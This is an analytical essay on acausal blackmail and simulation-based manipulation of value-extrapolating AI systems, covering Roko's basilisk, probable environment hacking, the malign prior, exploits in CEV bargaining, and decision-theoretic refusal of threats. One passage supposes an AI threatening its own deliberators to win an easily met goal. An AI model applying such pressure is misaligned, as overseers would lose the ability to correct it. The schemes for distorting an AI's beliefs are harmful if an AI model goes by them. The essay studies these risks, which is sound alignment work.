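In 2007, Rolf Nelson proposed using simulations against a dangerous AI, before anyone worried about their use against a well-meaning one. He developed the plan on the blog that includes *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). People would publicly promise that, if they manage to build a friendly AI, they will have it recreate the rogue AI that might have arisen instead and place the copy in a simulated world. The copy would get its reward if it left humans a reasonable degree of freedom, and nothing otherwise. A real rogue AI that learned of the promise could not be sure whether it was real or simulated.

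Nelson gave the rogue AI a reward of 1 for taking everything and 0.999 for taking over while sparing the humans. Sparing them is therefore better if the probability of being in the simulation exceeds 0.001. Under the Solomonoff prior, the simulation hypothesis could be about ten bits longer than the competing hypothesis and still meet that threshold. The threshold is lower than in the numerical case because the rogue AI gives up only 0.001 of reward by sparing the humans.

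Nelson thought the plan would probably fail. The AI might destroy the world before it considered that it might be in a simulation, or its builders might have programmed it to assume that its world was real. Its goals might also refer only to things outside any simulation. He granted that no human would accept the argument, and he suspected that Elga would not really surrender either, but he thought the small chance of success was worth pursuing.

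Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, prefers trades, like the deal that Bostrom's mugger offers, to threats. A successful future civilization would simulate societies on the verge of building advanced AI and give ten real planets to any simulated AI that took over but left humans alive and free on Earth. The AI would have to commit before it became clever enough to detect the simulation. An AI that values planets equally gives up one if it is in the real world and gains ten if it is simulated, so it should accept if its probability of being in such a simulation is above 1/11, or about 9%.

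The scheme depends on how many resources the successful civilizations can offer. Soares objected that if humanity is 75 even-odds coincidences away from success, only about one branch of history in $4\times10^{22}$ succeeds. Even if the survivors gave up everything they had, they could hardly secure one star for the others. Matolcsi thinks humanity's chances are far better, and suggests measuring them from 200 years ago, when the outcome was more open. Limited resources also constrain a hostile simulator, who needs enough computing power to make its copies a noticeable share of all the AIs in that position.

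### The extrapolating AI as the blackmailer

In July 2010, Roko, a user of the forum LessWrong, described a threat from the AI doing the extrapolation. An AI that follows CEV would want to exist as early as possible, because it could then prevent more harm. Roko suggested that it might therefore adopt a policy of punishing people who had known about risks to humanity's survival but had not given all their disposable income to reducing them. People who foresaw the policy would give more, so the threat could influence events before the AI existed. He thought people who had considered the argument were in the most danger, because they were more likely to be able to model the AI.

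*A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, by Rob Bensinger, points out that Roko was arguing against building such an AI, although many later accounts present his post as an attempt to frighten people into donating. He wanted to replace CEV with a goal that would not let an AI use punishment to motivate people who reduce these risks. Other users rejected his argument. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject for several years, which made it famous and led outsiders to assume that the forum's members believed the argument.

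Yudkowsky later wrote that he had never thought an AI based on CEV would behave this way. Blackmail and torture are contrary to ordinary human values, so an AI that extrapolated those values correctly would not use them. That is a good answer if people would still object to the punishments after ideal reflection. Roko had already conceded that punishing people would be unjust, but he called it "oh-so-very utilitarian". If the modelled people came to accept that saving many lives justified a few punishments, the AI would have no independent reason not to punish people. Roko's scenario could therefore arise without a hostile outsider, if the extrapolation reached that conclusion and the AI's decision theory let it carry out such threats.

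### Changing beliefs instead of incentives

A simulator can also distort an extrapolation without making a threat. Yudkowsky calls this probable environment hacking, and credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with noticing the problem and Nelson with an earlier, less general version. An AI might try to do what its programmers really want, and identify the programmers as whoever is causing the keystrokes it receives. If a distant superintelligence runs enough copies of this AI, the keystrokes most probably come from the superintelligence's simulation. The superintelligence can give the simulated programmers any wishes it chooses.

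Yudkowsky expects the attack to succeed by default under three conditions:

1. The AI reasons about the causes of its sense data, as a being that is itself part of the world.
2. It expects distant superintelligences to use something like FDT and to care about what happens in the region of space the AI could eventually control.
3. Its goals depend on its beliefs about its environment in a way that a false belief could exploit.

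The second condition explains how an attack can work without any signal reaching our AI. A superintelligence that uses FDT treats its decision to run copies of our AI as also determining what our AI predicts about that decision. Running some simulations might gain it influence over an entire region of the universe, so our AI predicts that the superintelligence will run them and concludes that it is probably in a simulation itself. The harm comes from our AI's own reasoning. The superintelligence would be even better off if our AI reached this conclusion and no simulations ever ran.

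An AI that extrapolates values can hardly avoid the third condition, because it has to find the people whose wishes it should extrapolate. If it has false beliefs about who those people are, it will extrapolate the wishes of people the simulator controls and report the result as honest, whereas an AI under threat still knows which result is honest.

The two attacks need different numbers of copies. With one simulated copy for every 99 unsimulated ones, a threat of 1,000 is just large enough to change the AI's incentives, but the AI still thinks it is 99% likely to be dealing with real people. If the AI acts on the most probable explanation, the simulator needs more than half of the copies to control the answer. If the AI instead weights each possible group of people by its probability, the simulator gets only a 1% share. Refusing threats is no defence once the simulator controls the answer,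 because no one has made a threat.

Christiano wrote about the dangers of specifying humans mathematically in *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011). In 2016 he argued that the Solomonoff prior may be "malign". Every hypothesis under this prior is a program that produces the AI's observations. One short program might describe a universe whose inhabitants learn to control the part of it that the program outputs. If they know that agents elsewhere rely on the Solomonoff prior, they can reproduce those agents' observations up to an important decision and then output whatever suits them. This attack depends on the length of the description rather than the number of copies, so it can succeed if the inhabitants' program is even a few bits shorter than an accurate description of the AI's surroundings.

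Researchers disagree about whether this is a real danger. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* is by someone who has never found the argument convincing. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, another writer recalls thinking that the prior was reasoning correctly. On that view, if the prior implies that an AI is probably in a simulation, the AI should believe it, and nobody has attacked the AI. The writer partly abandoned this view after discussions with other researchers. Even if the belief is reasonable, it is false for an AI running in the real world, and the AI's builders would get a report about the wrong people. They therefore have reason to worry whichever side is right about the prior.

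### Would anyone make these threats?

One common objection is that rival threateners could make opposite demands. When LessWrong users debated acausal blackmail again in January 2026, several asked why anyone should fear an AI that punishes people for failing to help create it, rather than a rival that punishes them for helping. A worried participant replied that the two are not equally likely, since an AI is more likely to want to exist than not to.

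Rivalry between threateners helps more here than in Pascal's mugging because the stakes in the numerical case are modest. Suppose the AI gives a 0.3% probability to punishment for honesty and 0.2% to punishment for distortion. If the harm from either punishment is 1,000, the expected loss is only 1 greater for honesty, well below the loss of 10 from complying. The AI can therefore refuse even if the probabilities don't match closely, unless the threatener raises the stakes as the mugger does.

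Threats from rival simulators may not cancel out either. Elga was uneasy that the fate of the Earth might depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats that believed they were Dr. Evil, each facing torture if it surrendered. The Defense Force could have answered with thousands, and Dr. Evil with millions. If three million copies of an AI face punishment for honesty and two million face it for distortion, the AI does best to comply with whoever ran the three million.

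Another objection, which Yudkowsky made in 2014, is that punishing the victim after it has acted uses up resources and cannot change what it did. He acknowledged that this argument relies on causal decision theory, and that decision theories which allow cooperation between copies might also allow an agent to follow through on a threat. Even then, the blackmailer would most prefer to be believed without carrying out the threat, so the victim has a reason to comply only if it knows the blackmailer well enough to rule out a bluff. Two AIs that could examine each other's programs might know each other that well, but a potential victim has strong reason not to try.

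This is a strong reason to think that few agents would carry out such punishments. It protects an extrapolation less, because an AI that believes a bluff distorts its report as much as one facing a real threat. An AI that understands Yudkowsky's argument will give the threat a low probability. The most vulnerable AI would be one that can imagine a distant blackmailer but can't see why the blackmailer would be bluffing.

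Modelling another mind is also expensive, especially if each agent has to simulate the other simulating it, and so on without end. Critch (2023), in *Acausal normalcy*, argues that advanced agents can avoid this by proving things about each other. One of his examples is Payor's lemma, a result in mathematical logic. Write $\Box x$ for "$x$ is provable". The lemma states that if $\Box(\Box x\to x)\to x$ is provable, then so is $x$. The proof takes six lines:

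1. $x\to(\Box x\to x)$ is true by ordinary logic.
2. $\Box x\to\Box(\Box x\to x)$ follows, because whatever proves $x$ can also prove what $x$ implies.
3. $\Box(\Box x\to x)\to x$ is the assumption.
4. $\Box x\to x$ follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. $\Box(\Box x\to x)$ follows, because line 4 now has a proof.
6. $x$ follows from lines 3 and 5.

Let $x$ be the statement that two agents both keep a bargain. If each agent will keep it once it finds a proof of $\Box x\to x$, the assumption in line 3 holds, so both keep the bargain without simulating each other. In a review published with Critch's post, the reviewer doubts that this works far outside toy examples, because searching for proofs quickly becomes unmanageable. If Critch is right, the difficulty of modelling protects the AI less as agents become more capable. But such a bargain requires both parties to be willing to act on the proof. Trading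 partners have a reason to be willing, whereas a blackmailer's victim does better if it is unwilling.

Critch also thinks it is misleading to focus on one blackmailer and one victim. An agent that reasons about distant agents has to consider a vast number of them, and they would gain from shared norms. He expects these norms to include respect for boundaries, such as getting a civilization's consent before affecting it with copies or other creations. Agents could support a norm by refusing to trade with those who break it, so a blackmailer might lose trading partners as well as the resources it spends on punishment.

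The review agrees that agents should think about the whole population of possible partners, but notes that powerful agents have less to fear from others and that humans may not be advanced enough to count. A participant in the 2026 debate similarly suggested that superintelligences might protect one another and treat people as people treat the microbes they kill with soap. Critch himself doubts that AIs would automatically discover or obey the norms. Even if most agents obeyed them, that might not be enough, because a single agent that ignored them could run a large share of the simulated copies.

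### Why human readers have no reason to act

Most people who have written about these threats think a human reader has no reason to act on them, mainly because humans cannot model a superintelligence well enough to tell a real threat from a bluff. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to make themselves a victim even if they tried. Imagining a frightening AI in general terms is far from enough. A future AI would know this, so it would gain nothing by carrying out a punishment that no one could have reliably foreseen.

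People also have little idea what a future threatener would want from them. Several participants in the 2026 debate considered this decisive, but the person who started the debate still thought giving in might change the chance of a terrible outcome by more than one in a thousand. Another participant put the change at about one in ten billion. Neither had a model of any actual superintelligence to base an estimate on.

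*Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023), by a LessWrong moderator, reports that a new user anxious about these ideas arrives about once a month. The moderator thinks it would take at least a planet-sized brain to simulate an AI precisely enough to make a specific deal with it. More explanation rarely helps these users, because they then look for an exception it doesn't cover. The post recommends sleep, exercise, time with friends and, if the worry persists, a therapist.

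The first commenter agreed that such threats probably don't work between humans and AIs, but was "pretty worried" about what would happen after people built advanced AI. A powerful AI might be able to model distant agents in more detail than humans can, and then the argument that reassures humans would no longer apply.

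## Threats against and among the modelled people

People today are poor targets for acausal blackmail because they cannot model a distant superintelligence well enough to tell a real threat from a bluff. The modelled people lose this protection because, in Arbital's definition of extrapolation, they know everything the AI knows and think as fast as it does. They may therefore react to threats that the real people would never have discovered.

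### How a threat gets past an AI that would refuse it

Suppose the AI in the numerical case would never give in to a threat. Left alone, the modelled people would ask for the result worth 100. But they learn of a threatener, and they think there is a 2% chance that it will respond to this result with a harm of 1,000. The result is now worth less to them:

$$100-0.02\times 1{,}000=80$$

They ask for the result worth 90 instead. The AI reports their request, honestly by its own standards. A good decision theory tells the AI what to do when it can choose between yielding and refusing. Here the AI is answering a factual question about what other people would want, so its own willingness to refuse doesn't affect the answer.

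A threatener cares only about the final result, so threatening the modelled people works if they would yield, even if the AI itself never would. Not all of them would have to yield, because CEV gives more weight to strong and clear wishes, and the wishes of terrified people tend to be very strong and clear.

Extrapolation might help the modelled people resist the threats it exposes them to. They also hear the arguments for refusing, including the argument that people who never give in attract fewer threats, and Arbital's definition gives them better self-control. Someone who would panic today might refuse after enough reflection. But much could depend on the order in which the AI supplies the material. A person who learns of the threat first may judge every later argument in a state of fear, and the phrase "if they knew more" doesn't specify an order.

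Some people would still give in to threats after any amount of reflection. A mother may understand decision theory well enough to know that a reputation for refusing ransoms would have kept her child safe, and still pay because the kidnapper already has the child. If the AI overrules people like her, it replaces their view of rational choice with its own on a question that still divides philosophers, but if it doesn't, the threatener gets what it wants.

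### Deleting strategic concerns

Arbital's article contains one instruction for removing this kind of influence. It belongs to a procedure for a bleak possibility, in which 90% of humanity would endorse, even after ideal reflection, a world where they could own artificial people and hurt them. The people who built the AI would regret having done so, but letting them edit the result would tempt them to take over the future. The article gives them a limited check instead:

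1. The AI extrapolates everyone on Earth as though nobody will check the result. If a modelled person worries about the check, the AI deletes the worry and continues without it.
2. The AI extrapolates the project's contributors, weighted by how much each contributed. They approve or reject the first result as a whole and cannot amend it.
3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out any decision process that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power. The contributors then vote on the new result.
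4. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down safely and people think again.

According to the article, the deletion stops the check from having "a UDT influence on the extrapolation and the actual future". A modelled person who reasons using UDT would choose what to ask for with the later vote in mind. Suppose the 90% value a world of open slavery at 10, a disguised version that the contributors would barely tolerate at 8, and the likely replacement at 2. If they know about the vote, they ask for the disguised version. The contributors approve it, but their approval shows only that the majority correctly predicted what they would tolerate.

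Nobody has made a threat in this case, but the contributors' expected rejection affects the majority just as a blackmailer's expected punishment would. Expecting the vote therefore changes the result that the vote is meant to test.

The AI also has to remove some strategic thinking from the contributors. Contributors might find the first result acceptable but reject it because they expect to like the second one better, or because they hope to redesign the AI after a shutdown. According to the article, they should judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow.

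Worries about distant threateners are much harder to sort. Inside the check, the designers know exactly which worry to look for, because they set up the vote themselves. The AI could not simply delete every worry about outside agents, because some are reasonable. Someone who wants peace with a neighbouring country has to think about how that country will respond, and a person who could not think about other people's reactions would have foolish wishes. The AI would therefore need a workable definition of a threat, and a mistake in either direction would distort the result.

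Deleting the worry also doesn't affect the threatener. If the threatener exists and carries out its policy, real people suffer the harm because the AI kept their modelled counterparts from considering the threat. Deleting the worry amounts to refusing the threat on those people's behalf, so it is a good idea only if refusing is a good idea.

### Deliberators with unlimited computing power

In another design, the modelled people have even more reason to think about distant agents. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) took up Bostrom's idea of giving an AI a process for working out its goal instead of the goal itself. He didn't think his version solved the problem of controlling an AI, but he thought it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results.

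The definition starts with brain-scan data from one person and selects a mathematical model of the brain that explains the data. It places this modelled person in an imaginary environment with an unlimited computer. There the person can deliberate for as long as necessary, build somewhere pleasant to live and create a community of helpers. The process finally outputs a number, and the AI acts to maximise that number. The deliberators can control the AI in detail by simulating its behaviour and making the number depend on that behaviour.

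The AI only has to reason about what the deliberators would decide, without actually running their deliberation, much as one can guess that a decent person would give torture a low score without asking. But the deliberators it reasons about have unlimited computing power, so they could model distant superintelligences in complete detail.

The AI itself might put pressure on the deliberators. In the discussion of *Formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano's summary of the proposal on LessWrong, one reader worried that the AI would use acausal control to make them define a goal that is easy to achieve. It could do this with a threat. Because the deliberators care about the real world, the AI might adopt a policy of damaging it unless they award a high number for very little. They would discover the policy as soon as they simulated the AI. The reader came to regard acausal control as a strong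 argument against indirect goals in general.

Another participant answered that the AI cannot influence deliberators who do not listen to it, so they should take no input from it and should not run a copy of it, just as they should not run any other dangerous AI. This is a good answer for the early stages, because acausal blackmail requires a victim who models the threatener. But it cannot be permanent, because the deliberators can control the AI only if they predict what it will do with their output. A reply in the discussion noted that they will let the AI in once they are powerful enough, because that is how they control it. Their safety then depends on learning to resist the AI before they study it closely.

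The deliberators may also stop sharing the interests of the people they represent. Christiano pointed out that, finding themselves with apparently infinite computers, they would soon realize their situation is hypothetical. He said that in their place he would change his mind about how much hypothetical people matter morally. A reader added that if human values are largely selfish, the deliberators might have the AI serve them instead of the biological humans outside. They would also become easier to threaten, since a simulator could create and harm copies of them.

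One participant suggested thinking of the whole design as an acausal trade. The AI cares only about the number, which the deliberators determine, and the deliberators can change the real world only through the AI. In the hoped-for deal, the AI makes the real world wonderful and receives a high number in return. The real people are not a party to this deal, so they benefit only if the deliberators stay loyal to them and bargain well.

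### Bargaining with people who want to do harm

An AI that extrapolates billions of people has to combine their conflicting wishes, and the method can give some people leverage over others. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) examines the parliamentary method, which Arbital's article adapted in 2016 from Bostrom's 2009 proposal. Each person has a delegate who represents their extrapolated interests perfectly. The delegates negotiate and then vote once on what kind of AI should take over. Cederborg chose a single vote because separate votes on separate questions can leave the AI preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

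The delegates must negotiate as if the AI will draw one vote at random and carry it out, although it will not really do this. The pretence gives even a small group something to trade, so that a majority cannot simply do whatever it likes to everyone else. Arbital's article presents the influence of small groups as an advantage of the method. For example, a few people who strongly object to hurting animals could protect them, since most of humanity would gain little from hurting them.

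The same rule gives influence to people who want to cause harm. Yudkowsky gave an example in his 2023 note to the article. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone but themselves. To the other 99%, heaven is worth 1, nothing at all is worth 0, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. The disagreement point, the outcome that the bargainers assume will follow if they fail to agree, is a dictator chosen at random. Its value to the 99% is

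$$0.99\times 1+0.01\times(-100)=0.99-1.00=-0.01.$$

The 99% would be slightly better off with nothing than if the minority created hell. The minority can therefore demand the entire future in return for not creating it, and everyone else's delegates will agree.

The calculation assumes that any dictator from the majority would give the rest of the majority a perfect heaven. If members of the majority disagree about what heaven is like, and each gets only half the value from another member's version, their disagreement point falls to about $-0.5$ and they become more desperate for a deal.

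More generally, let $f$ be the minority's share of the population, and let hell be $h$ times as bad as heaven is good. The disagreement point is then worth

$$D=(1-f)-fh=1-f(1+h)$$

to the majority, which would give up anything beyond that to reach an agreement.

| Minority's share | Badness of hell relative to heaven | Value of the disagreement point to the majority | Most of the future that the majority would concede |
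|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.98 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.899 | about 10% |
| 0.5% | 100 | 0.495 | about half |
| 1% | 100 | −0.01 | all of it |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | −0.001 | all of it |

If hell were no worse than heaven is good, the hateful 1% could extract only 2% of the future. They could extract more because of what Yudkowsky calls negative skew, meaning that the same resources can do far more harm than good. Far-future minds might be able to enjoy heaven as intensely as they would suffer in hell, which would reduce the skew, but nobody knows whether they will. A reviewer of Cederborg's post described the same problem on a small scale, with five people, one of them a sadist, and cake and spanking on offer. Under the same rule, the other four would concede everything if a spanking were more than four times as bad as a cake is good.

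Cederborg's own example shows that the majority could suffer a much worse outcome than losing the future. A tiny number of fanatics believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst possible punishment. They would trade a small chance of inflicting it for near-certainty of inflicting a lesser one. The heretics' delegates agree to the lesser punishment as long as it is mild compared with a small chance of the worst. In his illustration, the AI creates $10^{15}$ minds for each heretic, designed so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments these minds for $10^{15}$ subjective years.

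The lesser punishment can be arbitrarily bad, as long as a clever AI can imagine something far worse. If the fanatics are one in a million and the worst punishment is a trillion times as bad as heaven is good, the heretics would accept a certain punishment nearly a million times as bad as heaven is good. As in Pascal's mugging, a small probability doesn't limit the damage if the stakes can keep growing. But while the mugger's victim estimates a probability that might be right, the delegates respond to a lottery that the AI has no intention of holding.

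These bargains require the hateful minority to want something the majority can offer. If the minority's wishes were the exact reverse of everyone else's, no deal could benefit both sides, because any gain for one would be an equal loss for the other. But most hateful people also want resources, or would prefer guaranteed moderate cruelty to a remote chance of extreme cruelty, so a deal is usually possible.

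### Why a rule against threats does not catch them

A blackmailer would not cause harm if nobody would respond to the threat, but the people in Yudkowsky's example would create hell even if no one ever heard about it. He specifies that their preference is genuine and not a negotiating tactic. An AI that searched the negotiations for bluffs and threats would find a group of people honestly stating what they want. The majority gives way because the bargaining rule treats the group's wish as something that might come true.

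People who don't already hate others could also exploit the bargaining rule, because Arbital's definition gives the modelled people more ability to change themselves. Someone who understood that hating others brings influence under the rule might choose to become a person who sincerely hates them. Whether the AI would accept this change as part of the person's extrapolation depends on the design, but a test of sincerity at the end would not detect it.

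Some people might still hate after ideal reflection. Dale and Saad point out in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that humanity includes sociopaths and sadists, who need not be mistaken about any fact. The people who still hate may be very few. Arbital's example of a man who gives up revenge after a long talk suggests this, and a fanatic whose hatred rests on a false belief about God might lose it on learning the truth. But under the formula, a group a tenth the size has the same leverage if it wants a hell about ten times as bad, so the AI would end up giving the most influence to whoever remained most cruel.

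The contributor check might block this result. Contributors who saw a future run by the hateful 1% would presumably reject it, and the second extrapolation would leave out people who would disregard everyone else's welfare if they had the power. But the AI also has to combine the contributors' own wishes, and if it uses the same imaginary lottery to do so, one hateful contributor could gain influence over the check itself.

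Another possibility is to change the disagreement point to a world in which nobody builds the AI, and let the AI do only what makes everyone better off than that. No one could then extract concessions by threatening the others with hell. But everyone would have a veto, so one person who would rather have no AI than one that leaves heretics unpunished could block every proposal. Yudkowsky's note establishes only that a random dictator is the wrong disagreement point. This flaw had been in the published proposal for seven years, and he added that anyone who could not reliably see it, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

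### Requiring a person's approval

Cederborg's remedy restricts which wishes enter the negotiation. A preference about a person, whom he calls Steve, counts only if it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account. Everyone gets the same protection. The heretics don't approve of the fanatics' wish to punish them, so the AI ignores it and the fanatics' delegates can't bargain over the punishment. In Yudkowsky's example, a dictator from the minority could still keep all the resources but could not create hell for the others. This raises the disagreement point from −0.01 to 0.99, and the hateful 1% can claim only 1% of the future.

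Cederborg's rule is a large improvement, and it works without anyone having to detect a threat. But it depends heavily on which preferences count as being "about" Steve. A factory owner who wants to dump waste in a river may never think about Steve, who drinks from it. The rule protects the existing people whose wishes the AI extrapolates, so it may also fail to protect the minds the AI creates in Cederborg's own example. A fanatic could ask the AI to torment new minds without mentioning the heretic who would suffer from knowing about it. The AI would have to recognize that the wish is aimed at the heretic, or give the new minds protection of their own.

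The condition about well-being leaves another gap, because an inquisitor may sincerely believe that pain will save Steve's soul. Better knowledge would presumably correct that belief if it is false, and Cederborg is right that no ordinary reading of "concern for well-being" includes eternal torture. Milder cases are harder to judge. For example, a community may want to keep Steve from leaving his religion because it thinks he would be unhappy outside it.

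A follow-up paper, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025), extended the argument to every AI that does what a group wants. Cederborg thinks that giving individuals influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts is necessary but not sufficient for safety. He also rejects the idea that humanity has a will of its own that a bad rule misrepresents. Steve exists before anyone extrapolates him and can object that the result gets him wrong, but "what humanity wants" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a rule for combining people's wishes. Some rules let a narrow majority dominate, and others let a tiny cruel minority dominate. An AI that hurts Steve may have applied its rule correctly, in which case making it more intelligent would not lead it to discover a mistake.

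For the same reason, Cederborg thinks that safeguards added later might help but would not make it safe to start from a bad rule. One safeguard is a last judge, in his version an extrapolated person with a veto, but an error in the definition of extrapolation would affect the judge too. Another is a corrigible AI, one that accepts correction and could warn its designers about the outcome before they commit to it. The designers would first have to define corrigibility correctly, and if they failed, they would have no corrigible AI to help them try again. They could also let an extrapolated person choose the rule, but this choice is not a technical problem with a right answer, and that person could reasonably choose a rule that is terrible for Steve.

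He goes too far in concluding that Steve has no reason to expect help from an AI that follows a group's wishes. Most people wish strangers mildly well, and an AI that averaged their wishes would probably treat Steve decently even if he had no say. The disaster in his example happens only under a rule that gives extra weight to the people who want to do the most harm. But capable people thought the parliamentary model was fair for years before anyone noticed that it gives them this extra weight, and a protection for individuals would limit the damage if the next rule also has a flaw that nobody has noticed.

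The remedy is itself vulnerable to outside threats. The AI determines whether Steve approves by extrapolating him, and the extrapolated Steve knows about distant agents who make threats. An agent that wanted the fanatics' wishes to count could threaten something worse unless Steve approved of those wishes. If he gave in, the AI would record his consent as genuine and let the punishment back into the negotiation.

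## Refusing threats by choosing a policy in advance

An agent that threatens Steve to win his consent gains nothing if he refuses, so it has no reason to threaten him if it can predict his refusal. The same is true of threats against the AI. But a victim who decides only after being threatened will usually prefer giving in to suffering the harm. Updateless decision theory is meant to avoid this by having potential victims choose how to respond to threats as if they did not yet know whether they faced one.

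### Counterfactual blackmail

The researcher with the virus comes from a case that Soares and Fallenstein call counterfactual blackmail. Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays, because paying causes a loss of $100 million and refusing causes a loss of at least $150 million. An EDT agent also pays, because, given that the virus is out, it would rather learn that it had paid than that it had refused. The researcher foresees that either agent would pay, and so releases the virus.

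An AI certain to refuse would have lost nothing, because the researcher releases the virus only when sure of being paid. CDT and EDT agents miss this because they take the virus as given and consider only what to do next. Soares and Fallenstein recommend comparing policies instead. A policy of paying whenever the virus appears loses $100 million, while a policy of refusing keeps the researcher from releasing it. Comparing policies rules out no options, since an agent can always pick the policy of reacting to each event as it comes.

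A CDT agent would want to become an agent that refuses threats, just as it would rewrite itself before facing a copy of itself. If nobody has read its code yet, rewriting itself to refuse causes researchers who read the code later to leave it alone. If it had to design a successor, it would also build one that refuses.

### Retro blackmail

Rewriting itself to refuse blackmail comes too late for an AI if the blackmailer already has its original program. In retro blackmail, a researcher has a copy of that program. The AI knows this and can rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release a virus, but the researcher can work out from the original program whether the AI will do so.

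The AI would do best to commit to refusing, because the researcher would foresee the commitment and give up. A CDT agent doesn't do this. It reasons that it can't now change the researcher's copy or the prediction based on that copy. If the prediction leads the researcher to release the virus, a commitment to refuse raises the loss from $100 million to $150 million, and otherwise the commitment makes no difference. So the agent doesn't commit, and the researcher, who predicted this, releases the virus. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a CDT agent sure of being blackmailed would even pay $49 million to stop someone from installing the commitment, because it expects the commitment to cost it $50 million.

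Acting sooner doesn't help, because the original program is as old as the agent. A successor that a CDT agent designed would have the same weakness. Comparing policies doesn't help either if the agent judges each policy only by what it causes.

An EDT agent does better if it can rewrite itself before the virus appears. Committing not to pay would be evidence that the researcher has predicted the commitment, and therefore that the virus will never appear. But if the agent first considers the matter after the virus is out, it pays.

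UDT and FDT agents refuse in both counterfactual blackmail and retro blackmail, without needing to rewrite themselves. They treat the researcher's prediction as a result of the same procedure they are running, so when they imagine refusing, they also imagine the researcher predicting a refusal. UDT needs to treat the prediction this way as well as compare policies, because an agent that only compared policies would refuse in counterfactual blackmail but still pay in retro blackmail.

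An AI that extrapolates values could easily face retro blackmail, because its developers, and perhaps a thief, would have its code before it first ran. Someone who obtained the code at that stage and simulated the AI could make a threat that a CDT agent would never modify itself to resist. Greater intelligence might not fix this. In *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, Casper (2020) proposes that even a superintelligent system could keep a flaw in its decision theory indefinitely if the flaw did damage only in rare situations and left its ordinary performance intact.

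### The rule as a formula

UDT uses the expected utility formula from earlier, with a policy $\pi$ in place of the action $a$:

$$\pi^*=\underset{\pi}{\arg\max}\;\sum_j P(o_j\text{ if }\pi)\,U(o_j)$$

When the agent observes $x$, it takes the action $\pi^*(x)$. The probabilities come from its prior, before it has seen $x$. Here "if" means "if the agent's procedure produced $\pi$ wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure".

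Yudkowsky and Soares show the effect in a case called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she cannot stop the program herself once it is running. She starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. CDT and EDT agents who receive her demand compare $1,000 with $1,000,000 and pay.

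An FDT agent holding the same letter compares paying and refusing as policies. If its procedure pays on receiving such a letter, the blackmailer will send one and the agent will lose $1,000. If its procedure refuses, she will never send one. The agent therefore refuses, even though this means imagining that a letter it can see would not have arrived.

Now suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the agents who would refuse. Refusing then costs $900 on average, which is still less than the $1,000 cost of paying. An FDT agent that receives a letter by mistake will therefore refuse and lose $1,000,000, knowing that the blackmailer has misjudged it. If the blackmailer misjudges more than 0.1% of these agents, refusing costs more on average than paying, so the FDT agent pays.

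The hardest part is working out what would follow "if" the procedure gave a different output. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that does this by searching for proofs. In retro blackmail, the possible outcomes are $0, −$100 million and −$150 million. The procedure starts with the best outcome, $0, and looks for a proof that some policy leads to it. It finds no such proof for paying, because the researcher blackmails agents who pay, but it finds one for refusing, so it refuses.

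No computer could run this procedure, because it requires knowing whether a proof exists, however long the search would take. It also fails in an uncertain world, where it may be impossible to prove in advance what outcome a good policy will have. A third problem is that anything follows logically from a false statement, so if a simple program always refuses, the statement "if this program paid, it would get the best possible outcome" is provable. Soares and Fallenstein explain that the procedure avoids this problem for statements about itself, but not for statements about other programs. They had no satisfactory replacement, so the formula defines what the AI should aim for but provides no general way to calculate it.

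### The numerical case

In the numerical case, let $r$ be the chance that a threatener targets an AI whose policy is to yield, and $q$ the chance that one targets an AI whose policy is to refuse. A threatened AI that yields reports the distorted result and gets 90. A threatened AI that refuses reports the honest result and suffers the harm, leaving −900. The two policies are therefore worth

$$EU(\text{yield})=100-10r$$

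$$EU(\text{refuse})=100-1{,}000q$$

and refusing is better when $q$ is below $r/100$.

| Chance of a threat if the AI yields ($r$) | Chance of a threat if the AI refuses ($q$) | Value of yielding | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| 100% | 0.5% | 90 | 95 |
| 100% | 2% | 90 | 80 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 99.99 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.99 | 99 |

Refusing is the best policy if nobody threatens an AI that refuses, no matter how often yielding AIs are threatened. If refusing AIs are threatened just as often as yielding ones, refusing is worse, because the AI suffers the harm and deters nobody. Refusal works by removing the threatener's motive, so it protects the AI only against threateners who predict its policy and change their behaviour in response. In this case, refusing is better only if it prevents more than 99% of the threats that a yielding AI would face.

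That puts a heavy demand on the threatener's skill. Suppose a threatener exists with probability $e$, predicts the AI's policy correctly with probability $a$, and makes its threat only if it predicts that the AI will yield. Then $r=ea$ and $q=e(1-a)$, and refusing is better when

$$1-a<\frac{a}{100},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad a>\frac{100}{101}\approx 99\%.$$

The probability that the threatener exists no longer affects the decision. An AI that took the threatener's policy as fixed had to ask whether the chance of punishment was above 1%, but a UDT agent here has to ask how well threateners predict its behavior. It should refuse if they are right 99.9% of the time and yield if they are right 95% of the time. An expert predictor is therefore less dangerous to this AI than a mediocre one. The AI can benefit from being easy to predict, which is a reason to give it a simple and consistent way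 of handling threats.

For refusal to remain the better policy against larger threats, predictors must be still more accurate. For a threatened loss of $L$, refusing is better only when $q$ is below $10r/L$. With the loss of $10^{30}$ used earlier, an AI that refuses would have to receive fewer than one threat for every $10^{29}$ received by an AI that yields. Choosing a policy in advance does not by itself stop a huge stake from determining the decision, since a tiny chance that someone misjudges the AI is enough to make yielding look better.

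### Whether refusing is still rational after the threat arrives

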